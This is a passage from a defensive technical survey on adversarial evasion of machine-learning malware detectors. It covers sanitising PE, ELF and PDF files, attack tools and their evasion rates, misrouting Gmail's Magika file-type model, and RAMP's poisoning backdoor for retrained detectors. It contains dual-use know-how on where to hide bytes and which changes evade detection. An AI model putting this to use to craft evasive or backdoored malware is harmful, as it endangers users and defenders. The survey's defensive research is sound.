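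EXE-scanner helps most at the strict setting of 0.01%, where the main detector alone would catch 319 of the 1,000 files and adding EXE-scanner more than doubles that number. At 1%, EXE-scanner raises the number from 912 to 973.

If there were 10 adversarial executables among the million harmless files instead of 1,000, the system would catch about seven at the 0.01% setting, and only 7% of its alarms would be correct. If the false positive rate drifted to the 3.51% measured on files from 2022 onwards, the million harmless files would produce 35,100 false alarms.

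### A public collection of adversarial executables

Defenders who want to train a similar classifier need many modified programs. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) provides two collections, one of 44,347 files labelled by malware family and one of 33,596 labelled by type, such as spyware. Five attack tools produced the files. One of them, MalwareTotal, was run against both the 2018 EMBER model and the EMBER2024 model described below.

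| Tool | Share of family collection | Share of type collection |
|---|---|---|
| Pesidious | 47.5% | 24.1% |
| MalwareTotal, against EMBER | 20.6% | 29.6% |
| GAMMA section injection | 14.5% | 26.0% |
| MalwareTotal, against EMBER2024 | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| MAB-Malware | 7.3% | 10.6% |
| AMG | 2.0% | 4.9% |

The collection keeps at most one modified version of each malicious program, chosen mainly for its low EMBER score. Versions no more than 1.5 times as large as the original take priority, because some tools inflate files considerably. GAMMA, for example, increased file size by more than 1,000% on average in the type collection. Smaller versions also make the data more useful for training, since a classifier can't separate the two groups as easily by size alone.

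When the 2018 EMBER model had detected the original file, the modified version evaded it in 98.35% of cases in the family collection and 92.20% in the type collection. But EMBER had detected only 42.1% of the family collection's originals, so more than half of them would have evaded it without modification. A defender who uses the modified files to test a detector should therefore test the originals too.

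Commercial products were much harder to evade. Most of ten leading antivirus products on VirusTotal resisted the attacks well, though some of VirusTotal's roughly 70 engines missed many of the modified files. Attacks optimised against EMBER transferred poorly to these products, and tools aimed at other models generally did better.

A classifier trained on the collection may also learn the quirks of particular tools. Pesidious sometimes returned the same file for several inputs, or returned a file unchanged. The collection leaves out these outputs, but nobody checked whether the remaining files still run. If a tool often breaks programs in a characteristic way, a classifier can learn to recognise the damage, which wouldn't help against an attacker whose files work. A defender can test for this by leaving one tool out of the training data and measuring detection on the files that tool produced.

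The collection's creators also tested how much adversarial training depends on correct labels. A tree model trained without modified files missed 26.1% of the family collection's adversarial test files. Adding correctly labelled modified files generally reduced this rate, but adding such files with the label "harmless" raised it sharply, to 92.8% when they made up just 0.5% of the training data.

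This can happen by accident if a company labels new files with a detector that the attack also evades. In the family collection, adversarial training still helped when 10% of the added files had the wrong label, but at 20% it made the model worse. Ordinary tests barely reveal the problem, because the model's F1 score on unmodified files stayed at about 0.996 even with the 0.5% of mislabelled files. The company would have to test each new model on correctly labelled adversarial files to notice the problem.

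### New features and a harder test

The 2018 EMBER features leave out several of the traces that format-aware checks use. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, published a new version with 2,568 measurements instead of 2,381. Many of the additions concern the file's structure:

- every field of the DOS header
- the section count as recorded in the PE header, and the ratio of each section's size in the file to its size in memory
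- the data directories and the entries in the Rich header
- details of the signature, such as whether the publisher signed the certificate itself and how far its date is from the program's build date
- 88 measurements that record warnings and errors from the parser.

The DOS header fields could help with the changes that left no clear trace in EXE-scanner. They include the pointer at 0x3C, so a classifier can also learn that 0x2F0 is an unusual position for the PE header. The parser warnings let it learn which structural errors are more common in malware and which also occur in ordinary software. With hand-written checks, the defender has to decide this for each error.

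Joyce and colleagues trained a tree model on files first submitted to VirusTotal over 52 weeks, and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. The collection covers six file formats, and about 2.3 million of the training files are PE files. The model detected 94.48% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as harmless only if no antivirus engine flagged it on a later scan, and as malicious only if at least five unrelated engines did. They left out unclear cases, so the false positive rate may be higher in practice, where one or two engines sometimes flag harmless programs.

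The newer model also detected 97.6% of the original malware in the 2026 family collection, compared with 42.1% for the 2018 model, and every attack tool had trouble evading it. These results don't show how much the new features contributed, because the newer model was also trained on more recent malware.

EMBER2024 includes a separate challenge set of 6,315 malicious files, of which 4,844 are PE files. No engine on VirusTotal detected any of the 6,315 at first, but at least five unrelated engines flagged each one when VirusTotal rescanned it a month or more later. Joyce and colleagues combined these PE files with the harmless files from the ordinary test set and measured how well a model trained on PE files separated the two groups.

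| Measure | Ordinary PE test | PE challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9982 | 0.9661 |
| Precision-recall AUC | 0.9983 | 0.6354 |

Precision-recall AUC summarises, across all thresholds, the share of alarms that are correct as the model detects more of the malware. Joyce and colleagues prefer it here because malicious files are rare in the challenge test. But that rarity also causes part of the fall from 0.9983 to 0.6354. Half of the files in the ordinary test are malicious, compared with 4,844 of 274,844, or 1.8%, in the challenge test. When malware is rarer, a smaller share of alarms is correct even if the model recognises it equally well, as in the example with a million files.

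The challenge files are also harder as measured by the ordinary AUC, which doesn't depend on how common malware is. On these files, the chance that a random harmless file gets a higher malware score than a random malicious one rises about nineteenfold, from 0.18% to 3.39%.

The challenge set is useful for comparing detectors on malware that real products missed, but it doesn't isolate resistance to adversarial changes. Joyce and colleagues did not determine why each file went undetected. Some may contain injected content, while others may be packed or too new for the engines to recognise. To test a classifier like EXE-scanner, a defender therefore also needs files with known modifications and their unmodified originals.

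## The same approach in Linux programs, PDF documents and other formats

The checks and resets described so far depend on details of the PE format. For any other format, a defender has to ask which bytes the program opening the file needs, and whether a sanitiser can find them without running anything.

### What Linux loads

Linux programs use the Executable and Linkable Format (ELF). Xinuos' *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the official specification, explains that an ELF file has two parallel descriptions of its content. Tools that build programs use the section table, while the operating system uses the program header table to determine what to load. A program needs the program header table to run, but not the section table. Only the ELF header, at the start of the file, has a fixed position.

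Each program header describes a segment. For each header of type LOAD, the loader copies part of the file into memory. The header gives the segment's position in the file (p_offset), its size there (p_filesz), and its address and size in memory. A segment usually contains several sections, but Xinuos' *Program Loading* states that their number does not affect loading.

Sections therefore matter much less than in PE files, where Windows loads whatever the section table lists. An ELF section outside every LOAD segment is as irrelevant to the loader as an overlay. A sanitiser can find the end of the loaded content without reading the section table:

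loaded end = max (p_offset + p_filesz), over all LOAD headers.

The table shows a small 64-bit program invented for illustration.

| Position | Content | LOAD segment |
|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | ELF header | First |
| 64–287 | Program header table, four entries | First |
| 288–19,535 | Code and constants | First |
| 19,536–20,479 | Padding | None |
| 20,480–22,527 | Variables | Second |
| 22,528–29,999 | Symbol names, debugging data, section table | None |

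The loaded content ends at byte 22,528. If an attacker appends 100,000 bytes, or adds an unloaded section of that size at the end, the formula gives the same result.

### Rebuilding a minimal program

The small tool *sstrip*, from ELF kickers, already makes this cut by truncating a program after the last part that the system loads, which usually removes the section table (manual page, 2011). In *ELF*, Lu (2023) proposed a similar option for the GNU build tools that also removes unloaded sections.

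Cutting the end leaves the padding and the headers as the attacker wrote them, so a sanitiser has to do more:

- It clears the fields in the ELF header that describe the section table.
- It removes program headers that the loader ignores. A header of type NULL has no effect, for example.
- It resets the physical address in each program header, which Linux doesn't use for ordinary programs. In the example, this field takes up 32 bytes across the four headers.
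- It fills the padding with zeros and moves each segment to the lowest position the format allows.

The last step relies on the rule that a segment's file position and memory address must leave the same remainder when divided by the page size. If the second segment's address is a multiple of 4,096, the first suitable position after byte 19,536 is 20,480. An attacker who widens the padding by 4,096 bytes moves the segment to 24,576, and the sanitiser moves it back to 20,480.

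The Linux kernel's *Linux-specific ELF idiosyncrasies* explains which header Linux uses when a program contains duplicates. It uses the first header that names an interpreter (the helper program that loads libraries) and the last header that sets the stack's permissions. A sanitiser that kept the wrong duplicate would change the program's interpreter or stack permissions.

An attacker can bypass all these steps by adding a LOAD header or enlarging the last segment to cover the new bytes. Linux then loads them, which creates the same problem for sanitising as an added PE section. Harmless programs also load content that their code may never use. For example, the UAPI Group's *Package Metadata for Executable Files* specifies a loaded section that records which software package a program came from.

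### Programs that need their unloaded bytes

Some Linux programs read their own file, as Windows installers do. AppImage's *Architecture* describes a format for distributing applications in which a small ELF program comes with a file system. The program mounts the file system and starts the application inside it. PyInstaller packages Python programs by putting their code in an extra ELF section named pydata, as its *api.py* shows. Cutting either kind of file at the end of its loaded content leaves only the starter program.

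Some systems that use ELF require the section table. Android, for example, checks it when loading a library and rejects libraries without one. A copy with the table removed is still suitable for a detector, but an Android phone couldn't load it.

### An attack generator for ELF malware

*Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Hrdonka and Jureček, 2026) measured how well changes to these areas work as attacks. It combined twelve kinds of change with seven sources of content. The generator tries each combination several times, keeps the three versions with the lowest malware scores and changes those further.

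The target, a MalConv network trained on 882 ELF files, detected 155 of 160 malicious test files before the attack. When the generator could use every change, 105 of those 155 (67.74%) evaded detection. Its results with smaller groups of changes show where the network is weak. Hrdonka and Jureček did not test a defence, so the last column gives what the format implies for a rebuilt copy.

| Changes available | Evaded MalConv | Would rebuilding undo them? |
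|---|---|---|
| Fill padding, append content | 49.68% | Yes |
| Widen padding, reorder segments | 54.84% | Yes, with care over the ELF header |
| Add, edit or remove sections and symbol names | 64.52% | Yes, outside loaded segments |
| Place the malware after a harmless program | 1.29% | Yes |
| Swap registers or equivalent instructions | 0.00% | No |

Rebuilding would undo almost all of the successful changes. In the unrestricted test, four of these changes made up 95% of the generator's operations: widening the padding, editing symbol names, adding sections and appending content.

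The inserted content mattered more than its position. Text strings and symbol names typical of harmless programs gave an evasion rate of about 67%, compared with 14.19% for text from Linux manual pages and 3.87% for both machine code and random bytes. The smaller effect of position fits MalConv's design, which discards positions.

The instruction changes failed, but they may work against other detectors. Hrdonka and Jureček cite ADVeRL-ELF, a 2025 tool that inserts instructions with no effect into a program's code. It succeeded against an image-recognition network 59.5% of the time. A rebuilt copy would keep every inserted instruction. The 2026 test was also small, and it doesn't show how much accuracy a detector would lose if it received only rebuilt files. Hrdonka and Jureček plan to work on defences and to test more thoroughly whether the altered programs still run.

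### Rewriting a PDF document

A PDF document consists of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts, which refer to each other by number. A cross-reference table gives each object's position, and a trailer near the end of the file identifies the root object, where a PDF reader starts. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* represents this structure as a tree and treats structural attacks as insertions and deletions in that tree.

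PDF editors can save a change without rewriting the file, which is called an incremental update. If object 7 contains a page's text, an editor can correct the text by appending a new object 7, a table entry for it, and a trailer that points back to the previous table. A PDF viewer then uses the new object, but the old one stays in the file. An attacker can append objects in the same way that nothing else in the file refers to. The viewer ignores these objects, but a detector that counts keywords in the raw file still counts the keywords in them.

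A sanitiser can remove unused objects and old versions of objects from a PDF by rewriting the file. It starts at the root, follows every reference, and copies the current version of each object it reaches into a new file. If it visits and numbers the objects in a fixed order, PDFs that differ only in this leftover content or in object numbering produce the same copy.

Unused objects are easier to identify in a PDF than unused sections in a program, because references between PDF objects are written explicitly in the file, while a program can calculate an address as it runs. But an object can be reachable and still have no effect, because PDF readers generally skip dictionary entries they don't recognise. An attacker can therefore link an object to the root through an invented entry, and the sanitiser would keep it unless it also had a list of meaningful entries. Exploit code that has taken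 control of the PDF reader can open the document on disk and use objects that the reader ignored.

Damaged PDFs are also difficult to sanitise. Many PDF readers repair a faulty cross-reference table by searching the file for objects, so a sanitiser that relies on the table may find different objects than the reader does. In *PolyDoc*, Anantharaman, Lathrop and colleagues (2023) rank PDF among the hardest formats to parse, partly because users expect every reader to display a document the same way.

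### Measuring decoded content

PDF objects often keep their content in compressed streams. An attacker can change a stream's bytes without changing its content by compressing it again with different settings. Decompression undoes the change. If *D* is the decompressor, *z*₁ and *z*₂ are two compressed versions of the same content, and *φ* is any measurement, then

φ(D(z₁)) = φ(D(z₂)).

A detector can therefore ignore recompression by measuring only decoded content, without rewriting the file. In the master's thesis *Evasion-Resistant PDF Malware Detection Using Statistical Byte-Level Features* (University of Dayton), Anvitha (2026) tested a detector that relies heavily on such measurements. It calculates 97 numbers from each document's raw and decoded streams, and a random forest uses them to classify the document. Anvitha trained it on 10,000 documents, half of them malicious, from the public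 malware collection Contagio. It classified 98.55% of test documents correctly, and 97.60% when it used only the 17 measurements that were new in the thesis.

That accuracy comes from real documents, but the thesis's main result on evasion comes from a simulation. Anvitha simulated how nine structural changes from an earlier attack would affect the measurements, and none of them evaded detection. Such a simulation can miss side effects that appear when a tool writes an actual file and the detector parses it again.

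The proof also covers only recompression, and only measurements that use decoded content alone. One of the three most useful measurements seems, from its name, to be the difference in randomness between a stream's raw and decoded bytes, and recompressing the stream can change the randomness of the raw bytes.

An attacker can also add streams to the PDF. Another of the top three measurements appears to be the lowest share of printable characters in any stream, which added streams can't raise. The third is a 99th percentile, which they can lower. If one of a document's 50 streams is highly random, it largely determines the 99th percentile, but after the attacker adds 150 ordinary streams, it makes up only 0.5% of the total and no longer does. Removing unreferenced objects before taking the measurements would force the attacker to link the new streams into the document.

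### Free bytes in forty formats

Sanitising a file requires knowing its format, so a mail service has to identify the format of each attachment. Gmail does this partly with Magika, a neural network whose output determines which malware scanner receives the file. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied whether an attacker could get a file sent to the wrong scanner.

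Magika reads 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the start, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues had the same model that Gmail used, so they could calculate which bytes most affected its decision. In a test covering 113 file types, they needed to change only five bytes to make Magika misclassify 90% of files when the files did not have to keep working.

To keep files valid, they then looked for bytes that an attacker can change freely. They used Mitra, a tool that covers 40 formats, and found three patterns:

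| Free space | Examples | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly unlimited | ZIP, RAR and 7-Zip archives, ISO disk images | The real content can start well into the file |
| Large blocks | PE, ELF, PDF, PNG, MP4 | The format allows comments, metadata or other insertions |
| Scattered bytes | Formats without room for a large block | Old fields, titles and names are still present |

For formats in the first two groups, an attacker can typically control about 2,000 of the first 2,048 bytes. Nasr and colleagues tested the attack on seven formats, including PDF, ELF and ZIP. Changing 13 bytes misled Magika on at least 90% of the files in every format. Office documents needed the most changes. The rise from five bytes to 13 suggests that requiring files to stay valid gives little protection, though part of the rise is due to the two tests using different sets of formats.

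They also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. To get it delivered, they had to remove the .pdf extension, because Gmail sends files with that extension straight to its PDF scanner. They chose a document that popular antivirus products had missed, so the test shows that misrouting is possible, but not how often it would get malware past a scanner that can detect it.

A sanitiser couldn't easily have protected Magika, because it would need to know the file type before Magika had identified it. The defence instead scrambles the 1,536 bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It splits them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each. In a standard round, changing one byte of a block changes four bytes of the output. Google trained its private model on scrambled input, so attackers without the key can't calculate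 which changes will make it misidentify a file.

Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who trains 512 substitute models with other keys. Attacks that changed 50 bytes succeeded only about 20% of the time. Scrambling took less than a microsecond per file, and Gmail now uses it. Training the network on altered files was less attractive because accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to below 90% when the training attacks changed 15 bytes. However, scrambling relies on a secret key and leaves the free bytes in place, so an attacker who obtains the model and its key can still succeed.

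### What makes a format easy to sanitise

Once the product knows the type, how much a sanitiser can do depends largely on whether the file lists what its reader needs.

| Format | How a sanitiser finds the needed content | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| PE | Section table | Windows also loads added sections |
| ELF | LOAD headers | Programs that read their own file |
| PDF | References from the root object | Linked objects that the reader ignores |
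| ZIP | Directory of stored files | Each stored file needs its own sanitiser |
| PNG | Decoding the image | Data hidden in the pixels |
| JavaScript | Parsing the code | Unused code |

PNG is the easiest of these formats to sanitise. A sanitiser can decode the picture and save the pixels as a new file, which discards comments, unusual compression and trailing data. This works because a reader needs only the picture. JavaScript is the hardest. Removing comments is simple, but an attacker can put the same text in an unused variable, and no sanitiser can identify every such variable.

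Strict readers help too, because they leave fewer irregular files for a sanitiser to interpret. But strict rules can lead developers to put useful data where it is harder to separate. PyInstaller, for example, has to adjust the headers of macOS programs so that the appended Python code counts as part of the executable, because Apple's code signing rejects anything left outside. A sanitiser therefore can't find that code by looking for data after the declared end of the file.

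## How attackers adapt to format-aware sanitising

An attacker who knows that a product strips unused bytes has good reason to put content where it counts as part of the program, as PyInstaller does on macOS.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) lists conditions for a realistic attack on a program. The attacker must be able to make the changes in an actual file without altering the program's behaviour. The changes must also survive preprocessing, and the file must look plausible to a person who inspects it. A sanitiser that cuts overlays removes appended bytes, so they fail the preprocessing condition. Forty extra sections would survive that sanitiser, but an analyst would notice them.

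As attackers move their changes out of the bytes that Windows ignores and into more of the working program, a sanitiser can remove less, but the attackers are more likely to break the program.

### Smaller changes and fewer traces

An attacker can sometimes evade a detection rule just by changing less of the file. A rule that flags files that are more than 50% overlay misses 1,536 bytes appended to the example program, because they make up only about 3% of the resulting file. Cutting the overlay removes the added bytes however few there are.

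Trained classifiers also detect small changes less reliably. *Updating Windows Malware Detectors* compares attacks by edit distance, the number of bytes inserted, deleted or replaced. Rewriting the DOS header and stub changed 117 bytes on average, and MalConv and EXE-scanner together detected 83% of the resulting files. They detected 96% of GAMMA's files, where the average was 321,978 bytes.

MAB-Malware deliberately reduces the number of traces. It is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which of several slot machines pays best. Here, each machine stands for one kind of change, such as appending harmless content, renaming a section or altering the checksum. The tool learns which changes tend to work and stops when the detector classifies the file as harmless. It then undoes each change in turn, retests the file and leaves out the change if the file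 still passes. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček et al., 2026) explains that this works because the tool treats the changes as independent.

If an attack tool appends data, adds a section, renames another and alters the checksum, but only the appended data was needed to evade detection, it can undo the other three changes. The final file then has one kind of trace instead of four, so a classifier that combines several weak signs has fewer to combine. The remaining change can still be large. In the EXE-scanner experiments, MAB-Malware's files had the largest average edit distances of all the tools, at about 0.9 million bytes for files made to evade MalConv and 2.7 million for those made to evade the EMBER model. EXE-scanner detected them mainly by their size.

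Those files came from attackers who didn't know about EXE-scanner. In a separate adaptive test, seven attack tools worked on 500 malicious programs and could query the original detector and EXE-scanner as one system. The table shows the share of altered files detected, with EXE-scanner's threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. The middle column comes from a larger set of files, so small differences between columns mean little.

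| Attack tool and original detector | Original detector alone | EXE-scanner added, attacker unaware | EXE-scanner added, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA, MalConv | 59.23% | 95.69% | 99.06% |
| Gym-Malware using scores, tree model | 93.51% | 94.69% | 98.17% |
| Gym-Malware using verdicts, tree model | 93.51% | 94.97% | 98.64% |
| AMG with a trained strategy, EMBER | 48.36% | 93.97% | 86.92% |
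| AMG with random changes, EMBER | 66.43% | 93.43% | 87.14% |
| MAB-Malware, EMBER | 29.44% | 76.47% | 38.72% |
| MAB-Malware, MalConv | 10.45% | 89.93% | 17.92% |

Being able to query EXE-scanner did not help GAMMA. It was configured to inject ten sections, so it could choose their content but could hardly avoid the high section count that makes its files detectable. MAB-Malware can switch to another kind of change when one stops working. EXE-scanner caught 90% of MAB-Malware's output against MalConv when tested on ready-made files, but 18% once the attacker adapted, so a defender who ran only the first test would have overestimated the protection.

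Some other tools may have been detected at high rates partly because they adapted little. AMG's strategy, for example, had been trained earlier against the EMBER model. The test also left out attacks that calculate which bytes to change, because those need a different kind of model from EXE-scanner's decision trees.

### Content inside ordinary sections

An attacker can also edit the section table so that appended data counts as part of the last section. Suppose the attacker adds 4,096 bytes after the example's .rsrc section and changes the section's size in the file from 0x1000 to 0x2000 in its table entry. The overlay formula then returns 47,104, which is the end of the file, so the sanitiser finds nothing to cut.

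If the section's virtual size is still 0xF80, the section now has 4,224 bytes of slack in the file. This is far more than rounding can produce, and clearing the slack removes the added content. If the attacker also raises the virtual size, the slack can return to 128 bytes, and Windows maps the content into memory.

Injected content can still leave evidence inside a section. The resource directory lists the position and length of every icon and menu, so a checker can find 4,096 bytes that belong to none of them. The .text and .data sections have no such list, so the sanitiser would have to work out whether the program's code uses the bytes.

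*Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* describes an attack that moves content from the middle of a section into an enlarged last section and fills the space with bytes chosen to lower the malware score. When the program starts, a short added routine copies the original content back before the malware runs.

The checks for unused content all fail against this attack. It creates no overlay, gap or additional section, and a sanitiser can't delete the altered section because the program needs it. Having Windows map the file doesn't help either, because the program restores its content only after it starts running.

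The attack leaves other traces. The program's first instruction is at the end of the code section, and the altered section has to be writable. The last section has grown, and Windows can no longer load the program at a different address. But packed programs can have similar traces. Running the program briefly and then examining its memory would give the detector the restored content.

The table shows how often the altered files evaded detection when the attacker knew the whole model and used gradient descent, which calculates how each byte affects the score.

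| Location of the added content | Evaded MalConv |
|---|---|
| End of the file | 16.17% |
| Inside .text | 63.45% |
| Inside .data | 69.77% |
| Inside .rdata | 92.31% |

Against MalConv2, the best rate for content placed inside a section was 97.93%, compared with 4.01% for appended content. A different way of choosing the bytes raised the rate for appended content to 54.75%, so location explains only part of the difference.

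The comparison also uses different sets of files. The researchers appended content to 500 programs, but each of the three sections was large enough in only 145 to 260 programs. They trained their detectors on 6,000 malicious files and only 1,000 harmless ones. A model that labelled every file malicious would be about 86% accurate on such a mixture, not far below the 94% they report for MalConv. The attack clearly gets past checks for unused content, but these evasion rates may not apply to a better-trained detector.

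### Imports the program doesn't use

Windows needs the import table to start a program, so a sanitiser can't strip it. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra imports can make malware resemble a particular kind of ordinary software, such as office or security tools. Their detector combined four classifiers and used only the list of imported functions. They trained and tested it on 3,799 programs, 678 of them malicious.

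A neural network chose which imports to add to each malicious program and never removed any. Dautartas and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods, which added either the most common imports of the target category or random ones. The table gives the share of malware detected, averaged over 20 runs.

| Added imports | Chosen for each program | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
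| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

The malicious programs had 111 imports on average, so adding 20 increases the number by only 18%. A limit on the number of imports would have to be very strict to catch that. The choice of imports matters much more than the number, and 99% of the files that evaded detection with 20 additions ended up in the intended category.

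These results describe changes to lists of imports, not to working files. Dautartas and colleagues also added 50 imports to each of ten real programs, and the average number of VirusTotal engines that detected a program fell from 48.7 to 22.3. To do this, they gave each program two new sections, one with a rebuilt import table and one with code that redirects the original calls.

A detector that measures only imports ignores those sections, but a format-aware check can find them. The sections also make the VirusTotal result harder to interpret, because Dautartas and colleagues report no comparison with files that had the new sections but no new imports. The drop may have come partly from the rebuilding.

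Added imports can also be detected because no instruction in the program calls the added functions, and an unchanged Rich header still contains roughly the old number of imports. A monotonic model offers stronger protection against them.

### Changes to the code

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* presents MalGuise, a tool that alters the malware's own code. It changes both the nodes and the links of the program's control-flow graph, where each node is a block of instructions and each link shows where execution can go next. To do this, it moves a function call out of its block, adds instructions that have no effect, and connects the pieces with jumps.

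MalGuise puts its new code in the slack of the code section if it fits, and otherwise in a new section. The program runs this code, so removing it would break the program. MalGuise also adjusts the section sizes, so the formula for slack may no longer count the space as unused.

The researchers tested MalGuise on 10,000 malicious programs against MalConv and two detectors that analyse control-flow graphs, MalGraph and Magic. With each detector's threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, 97.47% of the malware that MalGraph had detected evaded it after MalGuise modified the files. The rate was 99.29% for Magic and 34.36% for MalConv, but MalConv's rose to 97.76% when the researchers limited MalGuise to the 25 most frequently used kinds of inserted instruction. Over 98% of the files that evaded detection needed changes to no more than four blocks.

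On 1,000 programs, MalGuise evaded Kaspersky's antivirus product 11.29% of the time and Microsoft Defender ATP 70.63% of the time. Its evasion rates against three other products were between these two.

Changing code is riskier for the attacker than appending bytes. The researchers ran a tenth of the successful files in an isolated environment and compared the system functions they called with those of the originals. Between 91% and 94% behaved the same. Some of the failures were programs whose overlays had been disturbed by the changes.

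The researchers also tested rules written with full knowledge of MalGuise.

| Rule | MalGuise files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Another executable section besides .text | 70.15% | 5.66% |
| A call and a jump with ineffective instructions between them | 96.91% | 52.16% |
| Both of these | 67.75% | 2.95% |

The section rule misses files whose new code fitted into the slack space. Even the combined rule flags almost 3% of harmless files, which exceeds a 1% limit.

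The closest equivalent to a sanitiser for code is an optimiser that removes ineffective instructions and simplifies jumps. Running one such optimiser, Optimice, before the detectors reduced MalGuise's evasion rate from 97.47% to 80.26% against MalGraph, from 99.29% to 93.85% against Magic and from 97.76% to 74.63% against MalConv. Optimice recognises only some of MalGuise's insertions, and the limit on identifying unused sections applies here too.

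### Packed and encrypted programs

Packing hides the program's original bytes almost completely until the program starts. The headers of a packed file can be entirely regular, and a sanitiser can't separate harmless content from malware inside the encrypted data. Encoding malware inside a dropper, the method that beat PEberus, has a similar effect.

But packing alone is often a poor way to evade a static detector. In the MalGuise experiments, the packers and protectors UPX, VMProtect and Enigma each got at most 3.3% of the malware past any of the three detectors at a 1% false positive rate. At a stricter 0.1%, however, UPX got 39.8% past Magic.

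The remaining evidence is signs of the packing itself, such as nearly random data, a short import table or a familiar unpacking routine. Protected commercial software has these signs too. Static checks can therefore detect hidden content more easily than they can identify it.

Packing also limits how far the other results apply. The experiments that opened space inside sections excluded packed malware, and Ponte and colleagues treat packing as a separate problem in their tests of staged detectors.

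### Training against an attacker who keeps adapting

One round of adversarial training prepares a detector only for files that evaded its previous version. After such training, the MalGuise attack still evaded the detectors MalConv 50.68% of the time, MalGraph 55.33% and Magic 83.10%.

Jurečková and colleagues repeated the cycle with MAB-Malware as the attacker. Let *D* be the original training data, and let *A*ᵢ be the adversarial files that evade detector *f*ᵢ. The next detector learns from the original data and all the adversarial files so far:

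fᵢ₊₁ = train(D ∪ A₀ ∪ A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aᵢ).

The attacker then starts again from the original malware and tries to evade the new detector. The process stops when the attacker finds few or no new evasions.

The test was run separately on three malware families, with 250 malicious and 250 harmless files for each. The detector was a random forest using EMBER features. The table shows how often MAB-Malware evaded it.

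| Malware family | No adversarial training | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round was nearly enough for Mokes but did almost nothing for DCRat. For Strab, the number of new adversarial files per round was 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1. The drop to 25 did not mean the attacker was running out of options, since the next round produced almost four times as many. Against the final Strab detector, a successful evasion took an average of 3,118 queries, up from 31.

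Accuracy on unmodified files didn't fall, but each detector had to recognise only one malware family. The test sets were also small. The percentages are consistent with about 50 malicious files per family, and zero evasions in 50 attempts is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 6%. MAB-Malware generated the attacks in both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detectors would catch malware modified by a tool that makes other kinds of changes.

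### Staged systems and what the attacker knows

Behavioural analysis should help against packing and code changes, because the malware still has to carry out its actions. Ponte and colleagues measured how much this analysis adds in OBELISK, a research system with the usual three stages of a commercial product: 236 detection rules, a tree model using EMBER features, and a neural network that reads a report of what the program did in an emulator (software that imitates Windows).

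The attacks injected sections or appended up to 1.5 KB. Ponte and colleagues prepared them with four levels of knowledge about OBELISK: none of its parts, only the rules, only the tree model, or both the rules and the model.

The rules stopped about 75% of the attacks on the version that runs the most files when the attacker didn't know them, and about 25% when the attacker did. An attacker who knows the rules can avoid copying sections that match them. Keeping the rules secret therefore helps, but many products store them on users' computers, where an attacker can extract them.

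The behavioural stage added little. When Ponte and colleagues trained it on all the available reports, it stopped some attacks, but the version trained on the fewest reports stopped almost none of those that had passed the earlier stages. They see this as a general weakness of current behavioural detection, which is less accurate than static detection.

The attacks didn't change what the malware does, so they didn't cause the weak result by misleading the behavioural stage. An attacker who also delayed malicious actions or detected the emulator would probably do better. So although a trial run can reveal hidden code, it is a less reliable fallback than that suggests, at least when a model like this one interprets the results.

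Robustness also depends on which files OBELISK runs. Some versions skip the trial run when the tree model is confident that a file is harmless. The most robust version runs every file that the earlier stages haven't flagged, but it takes more than four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others. With a moderate confidence threshold, even the least robust group of faster versions had an average attack detection rate less than 10 percentage points below that of the most robust version.

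These results may still overstate the system's robustness. Ponte and colleagues optimised the attacks against the early stages or a substitute model, because querying the whole system for every attempt would have taken too long. A patient attacker who could query the whole system would be at least as successful.

### Corrupting the next version of the detector

Attackers can also interfere with retraining, because antivirus companies update their detectors with newly collected files, some of which outsiders submit. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to plant a backdoor that makes the updated detector classify malware containing a certain byte pattern as harmless.

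The attacker writes the pattern, 96 random bytes, into the DOS header area of harmless programs, which the company correctly labels as harmless. On its own, the pattern has little effect on training, because the detector already recognises the programs as harmless. RAMP therefore also inserts bytes that make each program look malicious to the current detector. During retraining, the pattern becomes a useful clue to the "harmless" label. The attacker can later add the same pattern to malware.

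Xin and colleagues tested this with 40,000 files and repeated the main experiment five times. When 320 of the 32,000 training files (1%) came from the attacker, the pattern alone got 5.5% of malware past MalConv. Also inserting bytes into padding raised this to 73.0% on average, while inserting them by shifting sections instead raised it to 65.4%. The results varied considerably between runs. The newer MalConv2 was more resistant, with averages of 9.6% for the pattern alone and about 14% with either kind of insertion. Accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed, so a standard test wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

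Three general defences against backdoors gave little protection. One, which removes parts of the network that ordinary files seldom activate, lowered the attack's success rate against MalConv from 95.4% to 88.6% in a single run. Another tries to isolate poisoned training files, but it found none of the 320 in MalConv's training data.

Xin and colleagues did not test sanitising the training files, but it should work against the version of the attack they describe, because the pattern and the inserted bytes are all in places that a sanitiser can reset, clear or remove. If the company rebuilds every file in a standard layout before both training and detection, the detector never receives the pattern. However, an attacker who knows this could put the pattern in an added section or in the program's code, where it would survive.

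## Masking or outvoting injected bytes without knowing the format

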